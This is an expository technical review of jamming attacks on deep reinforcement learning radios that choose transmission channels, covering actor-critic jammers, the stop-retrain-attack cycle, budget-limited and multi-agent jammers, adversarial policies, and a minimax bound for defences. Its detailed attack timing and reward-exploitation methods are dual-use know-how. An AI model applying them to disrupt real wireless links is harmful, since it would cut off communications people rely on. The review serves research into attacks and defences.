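# Jamming attacks on deep reinforcement learning agents, and defences against jammers that learn

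## The learning radio and where jamming reaches it

In a jamming attack, an attacker deliberately transmits on a channel that someone else is using so that the receiver cannot make out the message. Radios have long countered jamming by hopping between frequencies or spreading the signal over a wide band. More recently, researchers have let a deep reinforcement learning (DRL) agent pick the channel, both to make better use of crowded spectrum and to avoid jammers. A DRL agent is a neural network that learns by trial and reward which action to take in each situation. It needs no description of the channels in advance, and it can relearn when they change. But its choices settle into patterns, and an attacker who watches for long enough can learn those patterns with its own DRL agent.

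Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Jamming Attacks and Defense Strategies via Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning*, simulated two such agents: a victim that looks for a channel on which it can transmit, and a jammer that tries to choose the same channel. The numbers below come from this July 2020 preprint. The abstract of the journal version, *Resilient Dynamic Channel Access via Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2021), describes the same attack and the same three defences.

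In *How to Combat Reactive and Dynamic Jamming Attacks with Reinforcement Learning*, Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues (2025) trained radios to adapt their channel, power and modulation to a jammer that listens for transmissions before it attacks. In *Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robust Access in Cognitive IoT Networks*, Abdolkhani and Hamouda (2025) made the jammer itself a reinforcement learning agent, as Wang's group had done five years earlier.

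### Sixteen channels, two of them good

The victim's task is called dynamic channel access. At the start of each time slot, the victim picks one of 16 channels and transmits on it. In any slot two channels are good, meaning that a transmission there gets through unless someone jams it. Transmissions on the other 14 fail. The channels take turns being good in a fixed round-robin order. At the start of each slot, the pattern advances one position with probability 0.95 and otherwise stays where it is for another slot.

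Each channel is good equally often, so a victim that always used the same channel would succeed in 12.5% of slots (2/16), the same rate as one that picked channels at random.

The task is hard because the victim finds out only whether the channel it used was good and learns nothing about the other fifteen. Control theorists call this a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The next state of the channels depends only on the present one (the "Markov" part), and the agent has to act on incomplete information about that state (the "partially observable" part). Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2019) point out in *A Deep Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning Framework for Dynamic Multichannel Access* that exact solutions are infeasible for all but small cases, because the complexity grows double-exponentially with the number of states. Their paper introduced the agent that later became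 the victim. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2018) had already posed channel access as a POMDP with correlated channels and applied deep learning to it in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Multichannel Access in Wireless Networks*.

For this pattern, though, someone who knew the order could write the best policy in two lines. A policy is the rule that maps what an agent has observed to its next action. Zhong and colleagues use this two-line policy as a benchmark. After a success, the agent moves to the channels whose turn comes next, and after a failure, it stays where it is. It stays because a failure means that the pattern did not advance, so in the next slot the pattern will probably reach the channel the agent just tried. If the sixteen channels take turns as eight separate pairs, which fits the accuracies that Wang's group reports, this policy succeeds in 95% of slots. No policy can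 do better, because the other 5% is chance.

### How the victim learns

The victim starts without the rule and has to learn a substitute by trial and error. After each slot it records a row of sixteen numbers: +1 for the channel it used if that channel was good, −1 if it was bad, and 0 for each of the fifteen channels it did not use. Its entire observation is the last sixteen rows, a 16 × 16 grid that holds sixteen results and 240 zeros.

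The reward is the same number, +1 for a good channel and −1 for a bad one, and the agent is trained to maximise its long-run average. Wang and colleagues mostly report accuracy instead, which is the share of slots in which the victim uses a good, unjammed channel. An average reward of 0.9 corresponds to an accuracy of 95%.

The agent has an actor-critic design, with two networks that take the grid as input. The actor returns sixteen scores that add up to 1, and the victim transmits on the channel with the highest score. The critic returns a single number, $V$, its estimate of the reward still to come. Both networks are small, with one hidden layer of 200 neurons each in the version that Zhong and colleagues built. The critic's learning rate is 0.0005 and the actor's is 0.0001. The actor has to learn more slowly because it relies on the critic's estimates, which take time to become reliable.

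Learning happens after every slot, in two steps. The critic first compares what happened with what it had predicted. The result is the temporal-difference error:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma\,V(G_{t+1}) - V(G_t)$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward for the slot, $G_t$ is the grid before the choice and $G_{t+1}$ is the grid after it. The factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. The error $\delta_t$ is the reward plus the discounted value of the new grid, minus the critic's value for the old grid. A positive $\delta_t$ means that the slot went better than predicted. The critic then adjusts its parameters to reduce $\delta_t^2$.

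The second step changes the actor, whose parameters are $\theta$:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \alpha\,\delta_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(G_t, a_t)$$

The term $\pi_\theta(G_t, a_t)$ is the actor's score for the channel $a_t$ it chose, and the gradient points in the direction that raises this score. The learning rate $\alpha$ keeps the step small. A positive $\delta_t$, which means the result was better than expected, makes the actor more likely to choose the same channel when a similar grid comes up again, and a negative $\delta_t$ makes it less likely.

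For a well-trained victim, a failure produces a much larger update than a success. Suppose the victim succeeds in 95% of slots and $\gamma$ is 0.9, chosen for illustration. The average reward is then 0.9 per slot, and a trained critic values an ordinary situation at about 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9. If the next situation has this same value after either outcome, a success gives $\delta_t$ = 1 + 8.1 − 9 = 0.1, and a failure gives −1 + 8.1 − 9 = −1.9. One failure therefore has nineteen times as much weight in the actor's updates as one success. Without an attacker, these updates cancel out because successes are nineteen times as common, but a jammer that adds failures upsets the balance at once.

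The main alternative to this design is the deep Q-network (DQN), in which a single network estimates the long-run reward of each action and the agent mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. Zhong and colleagues compared the two on round-robin patterns with one good channel, a harder setting than the later one with two good channels. With 16 channels, the DQN did slightly better as the pattern became more regular. With 32 channels, the actor-critic agent did better, and with 64, the DQN failed at every switching probability they tried. At 16 channels, the actor-critic agent also needed only about a tenth of the DQN's computing time per decision, largely because it does not replay stored experience.

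They also changed the channel pattern after training the agents. The average reward fell below zero, then rose again as the agents relearned, and the actor-critic agent's reward returned to its old level. A victim that can relearn a changed pattern can also learn to work around a jammer, so the jammer has to time its attacks accordingly.

Wang and colleagues trained their victim for 500,000 slots before the defence experiments began. Without a jammer, it reached an accuracy of about 95% when it always followed its policy, which is as good as the two-line rule. They also ran it with an epsilon-greedy policy, in which with a small probability $\epsilon$ the victim ignores what it has learned and picks a channel at random. With $\epsilon$ = 0.1, its accuracy was above 85%. This is roughly in line with the 86.8% expected from 95% accuracy in the nine slots out of ten where it follows its policy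 and 12.5% in the one where it picks at random.

The victim gives up those eight or so points to stay adaptable, since a victim that never tries anything new is slow to notice that the pattern has changed. The random picks are also the only part of its behaviour that its last sixteen results do not determine. With $\epsilon$ = 0, the same grid always leads to the same channel until training changes the actor, so someone who can follow the channel pattern can also follow the victim's choices.

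### Altered inputs and hostile opponents

Work on attacking neural networks began with adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered to make the network err. In the standard case, the attacker changes a few pixel values in a photograph, too slightly for a person to notice, and an image classifier mislabels it. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, applied the idea to agents that play Atari games. They tested four games and three learning algorithms, using both white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the network's parameters, and black-box attacks, in which it does not.

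In that line of work the attacker altered every frame. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, noticed that some moments matter much more than others. Their strategically-timed attack lowered the game-playing agents' reward while striking at a quarter of the steps.

All of this assumes that the attacker can write to the victim's input, which it often can't. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of traffic, where a hostile driver can steer into a self-driving car's field of view but cannot make a building vanish from the camera image. Similarly, the radio's input is a grid of past results in its own memory, and an attacker that reaches the radio only through its antenna cannot edit it. Wang and colleagues argue that adversarial examples are infeasible in some control problems because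 the attacker has no access to the observations. They instead train an adversarial policy, an opponent that acts in the same environment as the victim and has learned to make it fail.

Gleave and colleagues showed how well this can work with simulated humanoid robots. In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker and reach a finish line. A normal blocker stopped the runner in 47% of games, while the adversarial policy won 86% without ever standing up. It collapsed into strange postures, and the runner, which could sense the position of its opponent's joints, responded by playing badly. When the researchers fixed that part of the runner's input at an ordinary starting position, so that it could no longer sense what the opponent was doing, the runner won 99% of games against the same adversary. Training the adversary took less than 3% of the time steps used to train the victims.

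The mathematics behind this also applies directly to jamming. Victim and opponent play a two-player game, but if the victim's policy stays fixed, the opponent can treat the victim as part of the environment. The game then becomes a single-agent problem whose dynamics include the victim's reactions, and any standard reinforcement learning method can be applied. Wang and colleagues set up their jammer this way, treating the channels and the victim together as one unknown environment.

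The radio case differs in two ways, one of which makes the attack harder and the other easier. Gleave's victims were frozen after training, which the researchers defend as normal practice for safety-critical systems, whereas the victim radio keeps learning, so what the jammer has learned about it goes out of date. But the contorted robot won only through what its opponent sensed, so cutting off the opponent's view defeated it. The jammer's attack is cruder and avoids this weakness, because guessing the right channel lets it destroy the transmission regardless of what the victim can observe.

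### Observation, outcome and reward

An agent of this kind runs in a loop. It observes and acts, the action has an outcome, and the agent receives a reward and learns from it. Interference can affect the observation, the outcome or the reward.

Yang, Qi and colleagues (2020), in *Enhanced Adversarial Strategically-Timed Attacks Against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured what an attacker can do by corrupting an agent's observations. The paper involves no radio link, although Wang and colleagues cite it as evidence on jamming. It uses "jamming" to mean adding noise to a robot's sensor readings at chosen moments, so that the agent receives $s_t + \text{noise}(t)$ instead of the true reading $s_t$. Yang's group used three kinds of noise. The first set the whole reading to zero, the second passed the combined sensor data through a Gaussian filter, and the third was an adversarial example,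 which shifted every input value by 0.3 in whichever direction raised the network's error.

The attackers differed in how they chose when to attack. The simplest attacked at random, at most 40 times per episode. A white-box attacker used the victim's network to compare the estimates for the best and worst available actions at each step, and attacked when the gap was large enough for the choice to matter. It refined its weighting of the actions as it went. A black-box attacker, which had no access to the network's parameters, learned when to attack from records of the victim's states and rewards, and was rewarded more when the victim earned less. The researchers also ran Lin and colleagues' 2017 timing method for comparison.

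The attacks targeted DQN agents and agents trained with A3C, an actor-critic method, in three simulated tasks: reaching with a robot arm, collecting bananas from a moving vehicle, and driving a small car by camera. The table gives the average total reward.

| Task and victim | No attack | Random moments | White-box timing | Black-box timing | 2017 timing method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm, DQN | 30.2 | 22.8 | 4.2 | 6.4 | 5.2 |
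| Robot arm, A3C | 30.1 | 23.2 | 3.2 | 5.2 | 5.6 |
| Banana collector, DQN | 12.1 | 10.8 | 3.2 | 7.4 | 6.9 |
| Banana collector, A3C | 12.1 | 9.6 | 3.4 | 5.3 | 5.2 |
| Car, DQN | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Car, A3C | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Noise at random moments reduced the reward of the robot arm with the DQN by about a quarter. White-box timing reduced it by 86%, and black-box timing by 79%. The actor-critic victims did about as badly as the DQN victims, so the actor-critic design offers no protection by itself. Each figure pools ten runs under each of the three kinds of noise, so it is unclear whether the computed noise did more harm than blanking the sensors. The paper also states the limit of 40 strikes only for the random attacker, so the timed attacks may have done more harm partly because they struck more often.

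Even the black-box attacker in this study reads the victim's states and alters its sensor readings, but a jammer facing Wang's victim can do neither. Other radios expose more to a jammer. In *DRL-Based Robust Multi-Timescale Anti-Jamming Approaches under State Uncertainty*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) study a receiver that measures the interference power on every channel and feeds those measurements to its agents. They are more concerned with imperfect hardware than with deliberate attacks on the sensing, but they assume the worst error within a given bound, which also covers errors an attacker causes within that bound. A small measurement error can make such an agent choose badly. *Malicious Attacks and Defenses for Deep-Reinforcement-Learning-Based Dynamic Spectrum Access* (2025) simulates both an adversarial attack that requires knowledge of the victim's model and an over-the-air jamming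 attack that does not, and reports serious damage from each.

The jammer in the core study acts on the outcome of a transmission. It picks one channel per slot, and if the victim has picked the same good channel, the transmission fails. Because this radio uses the same number for outcome, reward and observation, a successful hit also gives the victim a reward of −1 and puts a −1 in the grid that guides its next sixteen choices.

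The entry in the grid can do more harm than the lost message, as the two-line rule shows. Suppose the victim has moved to the right channel and the jammer hits it. Without a jammer, a failure would mean that the pattern had not advanced, so the victim follows the rule and stays. But the pattern has advanced and is about to advance again, so the victim keeps failing on that channel until the cycle returns to it. With eight pairs taking turns, one jammed slot leads to about seven more failures without further jamming. A trained network may well recover sooner, since its input includes sixteen results and two failures in a row would be rare without a jammer (1 in 400). Wang and colleagues did not measure this effect separately, so how much of the damage it explains is unknown.

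Jamming can also affect an agent mainly through its reward. Tashman and Cherkaoui (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks in AI-Driven RAN Slicing*, simulate a mobile base station whose DRL agent divides radio capacity among three services: broadband, ultra-reliable low-latency links, and traffic from large numbers of small devices. The agent's inputs are the free capacity, which services have requests waiting, and their priorities. The base station holds this information internally, where an attacker cannot reach it. But the attacker can jam a service's transmissions, which lowers the agent's reward.

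The agent gains a small reward for each request it serves (0.4 for the low-latency service) and loses 2 points in every slot for each service that is in breach of its guarantee. For the low-latency service, the guarantee is that 95% of the requests in the last 20 slots got through. This service has a request in about 40% of slots, so a typical window holds eight. If one of them is jammed, the share falls to 87.5%, and the breach lasts until that request drops out of the window. The agent can lose up to 40 points from one jammed request. Its input contains no record of past breaches, so it is penalised for whatever it does during those 20 slots, including good decisions.

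The jammer, another DRL agent, could block at most five units of capacity. Broadband uses five units, and the other two services together use four. The jammer learned to leave broadband almost untouched and jam the other two, where the same amount of jamming caused more breaches. After the attack stopped, broadband recovered first and the other two services took longer, because the guarantee has to be met over a whole window before the penalties end. The attacked agent's reward also took a noticeable time to return towards its old level.

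## How the actor-critic jammer learns and times its attacks

The jammer first appeared in *Adversarial Jamming Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Dynamic Multichannel Access*, which Zhong, Wang and colleagues presented at the 2020 IEEE Wireless Communications and Networking Conference. The paper compared it with a simpler jammer built on a feed-forward network, which learns from recorded examples instead of by trial and reward. A second conference paper that year dealt with defences. The July 2020 preprint combines the attack and the defences, leaves out the feed-forward jammer, and examines what happens when the jammer is allowed to transmit only part of the time. The journal version followed in *IEEE Access* in 2021, and its abstract gives no figures.

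### What the jammer observes

The jammer has the same actor-critic design as the victim and learns from the same kind of error signal. In each time slot it picks one of the sixteen channels without knowing the victim's current choice. Like the victim, it then enters a single number in a row of zeros, and its networks receive only a stack of its most recent rows. The jammer starts without knowing the order in which the channels become good, and it never sees the victim's network.

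The number in the row is also the jammer's reward:

| | Victim on a good channel | Victim on a bad channel |
|---|---|---|
| Jammer picks the same channel | +1 | +0.5 |
| Jammer picks another channel | −1 | −0.5 |

The first case, worth +1, is the only one in which the jammer destroys a message that would otherwise have got through. When both agents pick the same bad channel, the transmission would have failed anyway, but Wang and colleagues count this as a partial success because the jammer guessed the victim's move. A wrong guess earns the jammer −0.5 if the victim's transmission fails anyway and −1 if the message gets through.

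Within a slot, the jammer cannot affect whether the victim's channel is good. It can only match the victim's channel or miss it, and a match earns 2 points more than a miss if the channel is good and 1 point more if it is bad. Against a healthy victim that is on a good channel in 95% of slots, a jammer that always matched would average 0.975 and one that always missed would average −0.975. The reward therefore trains the jammer to predict the victim's choice on good and bad channels alike, with double weight on the good ones, where a hit does damage.

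The jammer can also learn about the victim from the four reward values. A positive reward reveals the victim's channel, while a negative one rules out only one channel, though its size shows whether the victim succeeded on another. During an attack, the reward is −1 exactly when the victim gets a message through, so the share of −1 rewards equals the victim's accuracy. The jammer needs this accuracy to time its attacks and can calculate it from its own record of rewards.

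All of this depends on the jammer receiving correct feedback. Wang and colleagues assume that it can tell from signal levels or from acknowledgements (the short replies with which a receiver confirms a message) whether the victim was on the same channel and whether the transmission succeeded. While the jammer is only listening, an acknowledgement is enough to tell a good channel from a bad one. During an attack, the jammed transmission fails and no acknowledgement follows on either kind of channel, so the jammer needs some other way to tell a reward of +1 from one of +0.5. In the preprint, they simply assume that the jammer knows after an attack whether the channel was good. By default, the victim does not know this about its own failed transmissions.

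### Stop, retrain, attack

The jammer switches between two modes. In listening mode it picks a channel, records the reward and updates its networks, but sends nothing, so it does not affect the victim. In attacking mode it jams the channel it has picked.

Before the defence experiments, the jammer first listened for 200,000 slots to learn how the fully trained victim behaved. After that it could in principle attack without a break and keep learning as it went. But the victim also learns, and two channels are good in every slot, while the jammer can block only one. If the sixteen channels take turns as eight pairs, the victim can use either member of each pair, which gives 2⁸ = 256 fixed routes through the channels. Without a jammer, each route would succeed in 95% of slots. Constant jamming of one route therefore gives the victim a strong incentive to learn another, which the jammer would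 then have to learn from scratch.

Wang and colleagues designed the stop-retrain-attack (SRA) cycle to keep the victim from settling on a new route. The cycle begins with the attack. The jammer, which has already learned the victim's first choices, starts blocking them, and the victim's accuracy drops fast. Both agents keep updating their networks during the attack.

Once the victim's accuracy is below 30%, the jammer stops learning but keeps jamming. By then the victim's usual channels keep failing, so it has to try others, most of which are bad. Its policy changes from one slot to the next, which leaves the jammer little to learn. Further training would also do harm, because the jammer still receives +0.5 for following the victim onto a bad channel. It would gradually replace its knowledge of the good channels with the victim's erratic choices, and would leave the good channels free while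 it followed the victim across bad ones. The reward signal would be weaker too. Against the healthy victim, the jammer's average reward is 1.95 points higher when it matches the victim's channel than when it misses. If the victim picked at random, the difference would be 1.125, and the jammer would have no pattern from which to predict the victim's choices.

The jammer stops when the victim's accuracy rises back above 30%, or when the cycle has lasted 2,000 slots. A recovery during an attack means that the victim is learning a policy that works despite the jamming. Continuing to jam the victim's old choices would only push it further towards that policy. If the jammer goes silent, the old choices start to succeed again and the victim returns to them, which took very little time in the simulations.

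The jammer then reloads the policy it had before the first attack, retrains it for 200 slots in listening mode, and begins the next attack. This retraining would be far too short to learn the victim's behaviour from nothing, since the first training took a thousand times as long, but it can be enough to adjust a saved policy to a victim that has roughly returned to its earlier behaviour. The jammer spends 200 of every 2,000 slots relearning in order to keep the victim predictable for the rest.

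### The victim's accuracy under attack

The first test was against a victim with $\epsilon$ = 0, which always follows its policy. The victim's accuracy collapsed as soon as the jamming started. After a few thousand slots, it began to recover occasionally but briefly. Wang and colleagues attributed these recoveries to the jammer picking a random channel in a tenth of slots, which meant it sometimes did not jam the victim.

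They considered this victim too easy and ran the main experiments with the more adaptive one ($\epsilon$ = 0.1). Under the SRA cycle, the more adaptive victim's accuracy fell from more than 85% to an average of 14%. The moving average of its accuracy was 20% or less about 80% of the time and mostly stayed close to 10%.

A radio that picks channels at random achieves 12.5% without a jammer. No jammer can predict its picks, so one that blocks a single channel per slot hits it once in sixteen tries, which leaves it with about 11.7%. The trained victim's 14% is hardly better, and that average includes the quiet periods in which the jammer lets it recover. Despite its 500,000 slots of training, the victim would have done at least as well most of the time by picking at random.

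The 14% figure is the baseline for every defence in the preprint, but it comes from only one channel pattern, one victim design and one jammer. The preprint reports no spread over repeated runs, so a difference of a few points between two defences could be chance, though the fall from above 85% to 14% is much too large to be explained that way.

### Jamming in fewer than a third of the slots

A jammer that transmits 90% of the time uses a lot of power, so Wang and colleagues also tested one with a power budget, which has to choose when to transmit.

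The jammer's actor gives every channel a score, and the highest of the sixteen scores serves as a measure of confidence. The budgeted jammer transmits only when this score passes a threshold, and listens otherwise. It works in periods of 1,000 slots. At an attack rate of 0.3, it may jam at most 300 slots per period, and if it has used them up it stays silent until the next period starts. At the end of each period it resets the threshold so that the most confident 30% of the slots just past would have cleared it. (The preprint's wording ranks the scores the other way round, but only this reading fits the behaviour it describes.)

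The threshold is always one period out of date, so the jammer uses less than its full allowance on average. If its confidence rises, it uses all 300 attacks early and has to stop, while if its confidence falls, fewer slots clear the threshold and some of the allowance goes unused. The researchers tried to correct this with a more lenient threshold, but although the jammer attacked more often, the victim's accuracy went up. They attribute this to many of the extra attacks being unnecessary and making the jamming more regular, and so easier for the victim to learn.

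The victim's accuracy fell steeply as the attack rate rose from zero to 0.3, where it was 34.6%. Higher attack rates had little further effect. The jammer attacked in short bursts, most often of a single slot and always of fewer than ten.

Direct hits alone cannot explain why the victim's success rate falls to 34.6%. Without a jammer, the victim succeeds in at least 85 slots out of 100, and the budgeted jammer can block at most 30 of these. Even if the jammer never missed, the victim would still have at least 55 successes, but it had fewer than 35. At least 20 points of the loss therefore come from slots in which the victim was not jammed but chose a bad channel. This is a minimum, because some of the jammer's attacks must have missed and it did not use its whole budget.

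A large part of the damage therefore comes from the victim choosing worse actions after it is hit. Each hit leaves a false −1 in the victim's record and causes a large update to its networks. The experiment does not show how much each contributes. Testing the victim with learning switched off would separate the two effects, because the false entries would still affect its choices but its networks would no longer change.

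Wang and colleagues removed the budget in the defence experiments because they considered a jammer at full power the worst case for the victim. This is sensible for a stress test, but it means they never tested their defences against the budget-limited jammer, which would be harder to notice.

### The feed-forward jammer

The simpler jammer in the conference paper takes the last three channels as input and predicts a probability for each channel in the next slot. Zhong and colleagues trained it on 53 consecutive slots, which gave 50 examples of three channels followed by a fourth. It predicted the next channel correctly 88% of the time on further test data. They kept the training set small because a network that fitted the victim's original policy too closely would be useless once the victim started to change.

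Against an agent that behaves like the two-line rule, the network could achieve a hit rate of at most about 95%, so 88% is closer to the maximum than it looks. The network's input includes the previous channels but not whether the transmissions on them succeeded. The agent stays on the same channel after a failure, which occurs in about 5% of slots, and the network cannot predict these cases without the transmission results.

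The jammer's three-channel input also makes it fragile. If it loses the victim once and records the wrong channel, the error stays in its input for three slots and spoils its predictions. Zhong and colleagues dealt with this by running two copies of the network. One adapts to the victim during the attack and decides which channel to jam. The other keeps its original parameters and estimates where a victim unaffected by jamming would be, which is usually a good channel. When the jammer loses the victim, it fills the gap in its record with the second copy's estimate.

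This jammer also works in cycles, which the conference paper calls retrieve-retrain-attack-stop. It needs breaks for similar reasons to the actor-critic jammer. During an attack, it can only collect data on a victim that is performing badly, which is not the behaviour it has to predict. If it retrains for too long, its parameters drift and it can no longer do basic operations, such as taking the difference between successive channel numbers, so it has to return to its original parameters before each retraining. It also does better to break off early, because if it keeps jamming while the victim recovers, the victim averages up to 50% for a while. The thresholds were 40% for breaking off and 80% for retraining, so this jammer retrained only once the victim had almost fully recovered.

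The table compares the two jammers as the conference paper reports them. The last two rows are for a victim with $\epsilon$ = 0.1.

| | Feed-forward jammer | Actor-critic jammer |
|---|---|---|
| Data before the first attack | 53 slots of channel choices | About 10,000 slots of listening |
| Data for each retraining | 100 samples | 200 slots |
| Victim with $\epsilon$ = 0 | Collapses after about 5,000 slots and never recovers | Collapses at once, with brief recoveries |
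| Most common accuracy of the victim | 30–40% | About 10% |
| Accuracy that the victim stays below about 80% of the time | 50% | 20% |

The actor-critic jammer does far more damage to a victim that explores. The feed-forward jammer needs much less data. Zhong and colleagues conclude that it would adapt faster if the channel pattern suddenly changed, but they did not simulate such a change.

The feed-forward jammer's advantage is smaller than the table suggests, though. Its 53 slots of examples come from a second actor-critic agent, which belongs to the jammer and performs about as well as the victim. Training this stand-in on the same channels beforehand takes far more than 53 slots. If the channel pattern changed, the stand-in would be out of date too, and the jammer would have to retrain it or collect examples from the real victim. Zhong and colleagues mention that the actor-critic jammer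 has the advantage of needing no auxiliary network, but their slot counts leave out the stand-in's training.

The timing rules also differ, so it is hard to say how much of the gap in damage comes from the learning method. The feed-forward jammer waits for the victim's accuracy to climb back to 80% before it retrains, and the victim's good slots during that wait count towards its accuracy. The actor-critic jammer starts retraining as soon as the victim's accuracy passes 30%, or when the cycle reaches 2,000 slots. A fair comparison would run both jammers on the same schedule.

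### How much the jammer has to know

The jammer needs to listen undisturbed for a long time before the attack works as it does in the simulations. This takes about 10,000 slots in the conference paper and 200,000 slots before the defence experiments in the preprint. Learning is slow because the jammer gets the result of only one guess per slot. Throughout this period, the channels have to keep the same order and the victim has to keep the same policy. If conditions on a band change every few thousand slots, the jammer might never finish learning.

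The jammer starts each cycle from a saved policy, which is useful only if the victim returns to roughly its old behaviour whenever the jamming stops. This victim does so because it retains nothing from earlier attacks except their effects on its networks, and because its old choices immediately start earning rewards again.

The assumption of correct feedback is probably the most generous of the three. The jammer's observations, its reward and the timing of its cycle all come from this feedback. If the jammer misread one acknowledgement in ten, it would train on wrong rewards, use them in its next decisions, and misjudge when to withdraw. The preprint has no experiment with faulty feedback, so how quickly the attack would weaken is unknown.

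Later studies make different assumptions about what a jammer can find out. Abdolkhani and Hamouda assume it can find out even more. Their jammer observes the global state of the simulated network and checks at the start of each slot which licensed users are active. It then attacks only the unlicensed devices that share the band, partly because jamming licensed users would carry legal and technical risks. The jammer in Sagduyu and colleagues' simulations doesn't need to predict the victim's next move on the channel it watches, because it waits for a transmission and then jams it. It does have to decide how strong a signal counts as a transmission. Unlike Wang and colleagues' jammer, it can therefore miss weak signals if it sets this threshold too high, or react to noise if it sets it too low.

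*Malicious Attacks and Defenses for Deep-Reinforcement-Learning-Based Dynamic Spectrum Access*, published in the *IEEE Internet of Things Journal* in 2025, calls its jammer "closed-box", meaning that it has no knowledge of the victim's model. Wang and colleagues' jammer is also closed-box, but it has regular feedback on the victim's performance because it receives the victim's result in every slot. The 2025 study also reports that its defences made the simulated system more robust. Its abstract supports the general claim that these agents are vulnerable, but gives no accuracy figures to compare with the 14%.

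The core study also has only one victim. A 2021 follow-up by Wang, Gursoy and Velipasalar, *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Channel Access and Power Control*, sets a DQN jammer against several users.

All the results described so far come from simulations, in which every slot starts on time for everyone and a channel is either good or bad. Two other studies also used software-defined radios, whose signal processing runs in software. *Intelligent Jamming Against Dynamic Spectrum Access User* (2022) describes a jammer that uses deep learning to recognise a user's access pattern and then picks a jamming pattern to match, in one version with deep reinforcement learning. The paper reports that the attack worked as well in a demonstration on these radios as it did in simulation. *Cooperative Mitigation against Learning-Based Reactive Jammers* (2026), which studies defence, includes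 a validation on the same kind of radio. But neither study tests the SRA cycle, and recognising known patterns is easier than following a victim while it relearns.

### Several jammers that learn separately

A jammer that blocks one channel is a limited threat to a radio with two good channels to choose from. A stronger attacker would block several at once, but it would have far more options to learn about. *Multi-Agent Adversarial Attacks for Multi-Channel Communications* (Dong, Soltani and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of 15 channels and five power levels, which allow 75 ways to jam one channel. By the paper's count, a single agent that jams four channels at once has 75⁴ options, or more than 31 million, while four separate agents have 75 each.

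Dong and colleagues trained several jammers side by side, each with its own DQN-type network and no communication between them. Each jammer observes only the signal-to-interference-plus-noise ratio at the receiver in the previous slot. Its reward is the total loss of channel capacity that all the jammers cause, minus a penalty for the power it uses. The shared part of the reward leads the jammers to cooperate. If two of them jam the same channel when one would do, both are penalised for the power they use, but the second adds little to the capacity loss.

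Dong and colleagues simulated a band with five channels. They compared a single agent that could jam several channels with the group, and gave both the same total power. The table shows how often each cut the signal ratio to less than half of its undisturbed value, with the single agent first.

| Sender's pattern | Sender uses one channel: single agent | Sender uses one channel: group | Sender uses two channels: single agent | Sender uses two channels: group |
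|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same channel | 90.7% | 94.1% | 90.1% | 92.7% |
| Sweep through the channels in order | 72.5% | 79.1% | 77.2% | 84.5% |
| Abrupt jumps between two channels | 82.4% | 93.2% | 87.4% | 94.4% |
| Irregular hops with some randomness | 66.6% | 75.3% | 72.5% | 81.5% |

The group did better in every case, by 3 to 11 points. Dong and colleagues report that it also learned faster and more steadily, and they argue that a group can carry on if one of its members fails.

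On a band this small, however, much of the success may come from covering several channels at once. Against the one-channel sweep, a jammer that chose at random succeeded in 65.5% of slots, while a learning jammer limited to one channel succeeded in 31.4%. Jamming one of the five channels at random would have succeeded only a fifth of the time, so the random jammer must have covered several. The learning jammer's poor result makes sense because it sees only the last signal ratio, so it cannot tell how far even a simple sweep has got. Wang and colleagues' jammer keeps a stack of past guesses and results, which gives it enough memory to track the sweep. Nobody has yet combined this memory with several jammers on a band of sixteen channels.

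The senders in this study follow fixed rules, so the jammers never face an opponent that learns to work around them and have no reason to withdraw. The high success rates therefore cannot show how a group of jammers would fare against a victim that retrains. Dong and colleagues ran another simulation, which they describe as a test under realistic conditions. In it, signal strength varied at random, as it does when radio waves reach a receiver by several paths. Success rates changed by less than one percentage point over eight trials.

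## What a defence can guarantee and how it should be tested

The jammer cut the undefended victim's accuracy to an average of 14%, so almost any change in the victim's behaviour is likely to look like an improvement. A better yardstick is the accuracy a victim could keep against a jammer that makes no mistakes. Wang and colleagues compare their defences only with the victim's accuracy before and during the attack, and do not calculate this limit. The following calculation of it uses a simplified version of their setting and is not from their preprint.

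### One slot as a game

Suppose a single time slot has $k$ good channels, and both sides know which ones they are. The victim and the jammer each choose a channel at the same time. The jammer always blocks the one channel it picks and incurs no penalty for transmitting. The victim scores 1 if its message gets through and 0 if it does not, and the jammer tries to minimise this score. This is a zero-sum game because one side's gain is the other's loss.

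Von Neumann's minimax theorem applies to games of this kind. If both players may choose at random, the game has a value. The victim has a strategy that guarantees at least this value on average, and the jammer has a strategy that prevents the victim from averaging more. *Smart Jammer and LTE Network Strategies in An Infinite-Horizon Zero-Sum Repeated Game* (2019) uses the theorem in the same way to analyse jamming of 4G phone networks.

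Let $p_i$ be the probability that the victim picks good channel $i$, and $q_i$ the probability that the jammer blocks it. The victim's chance of success is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i\,(1-q_i).$$

If the victim picks each good channel with the same probability, $1/k$, its chance of success is $1 - \frac{1}{k}\sum q_i$. The jammer's probabilities add up to at most 1, so the victim succeeds at least $1 - 1/k$ of the time, whatever the jammer does. If the jammer spreads its blocking evenly over the good channels, each $q_i$ is $1/k$, and the victim succeeds at most $1 - 1/k$ of the time, whatever the victim does. The value of the game is therefore $1 - 1/k$, which is zero with one good channel, 50% with two and 75% with four. A group of jammers that can block two channels at once, like those of Dong and colleagues, would reduce the success rate to zero for a victim with two good channels.

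In the simulated radio band, even a player that knows the order and the current position predicts the next pair of good channels correctly only 95% of the time. If the victim picks between the two expected channels with equal probability, it succeeds in 0.95 × 50% = 47.5% of slots. If the jammer picks between the same two with equal probability, the victim can't do better, because the only other channels that might be good are the current pair, and their chance is 5%. So the value with this uncertainty is 47.5%.

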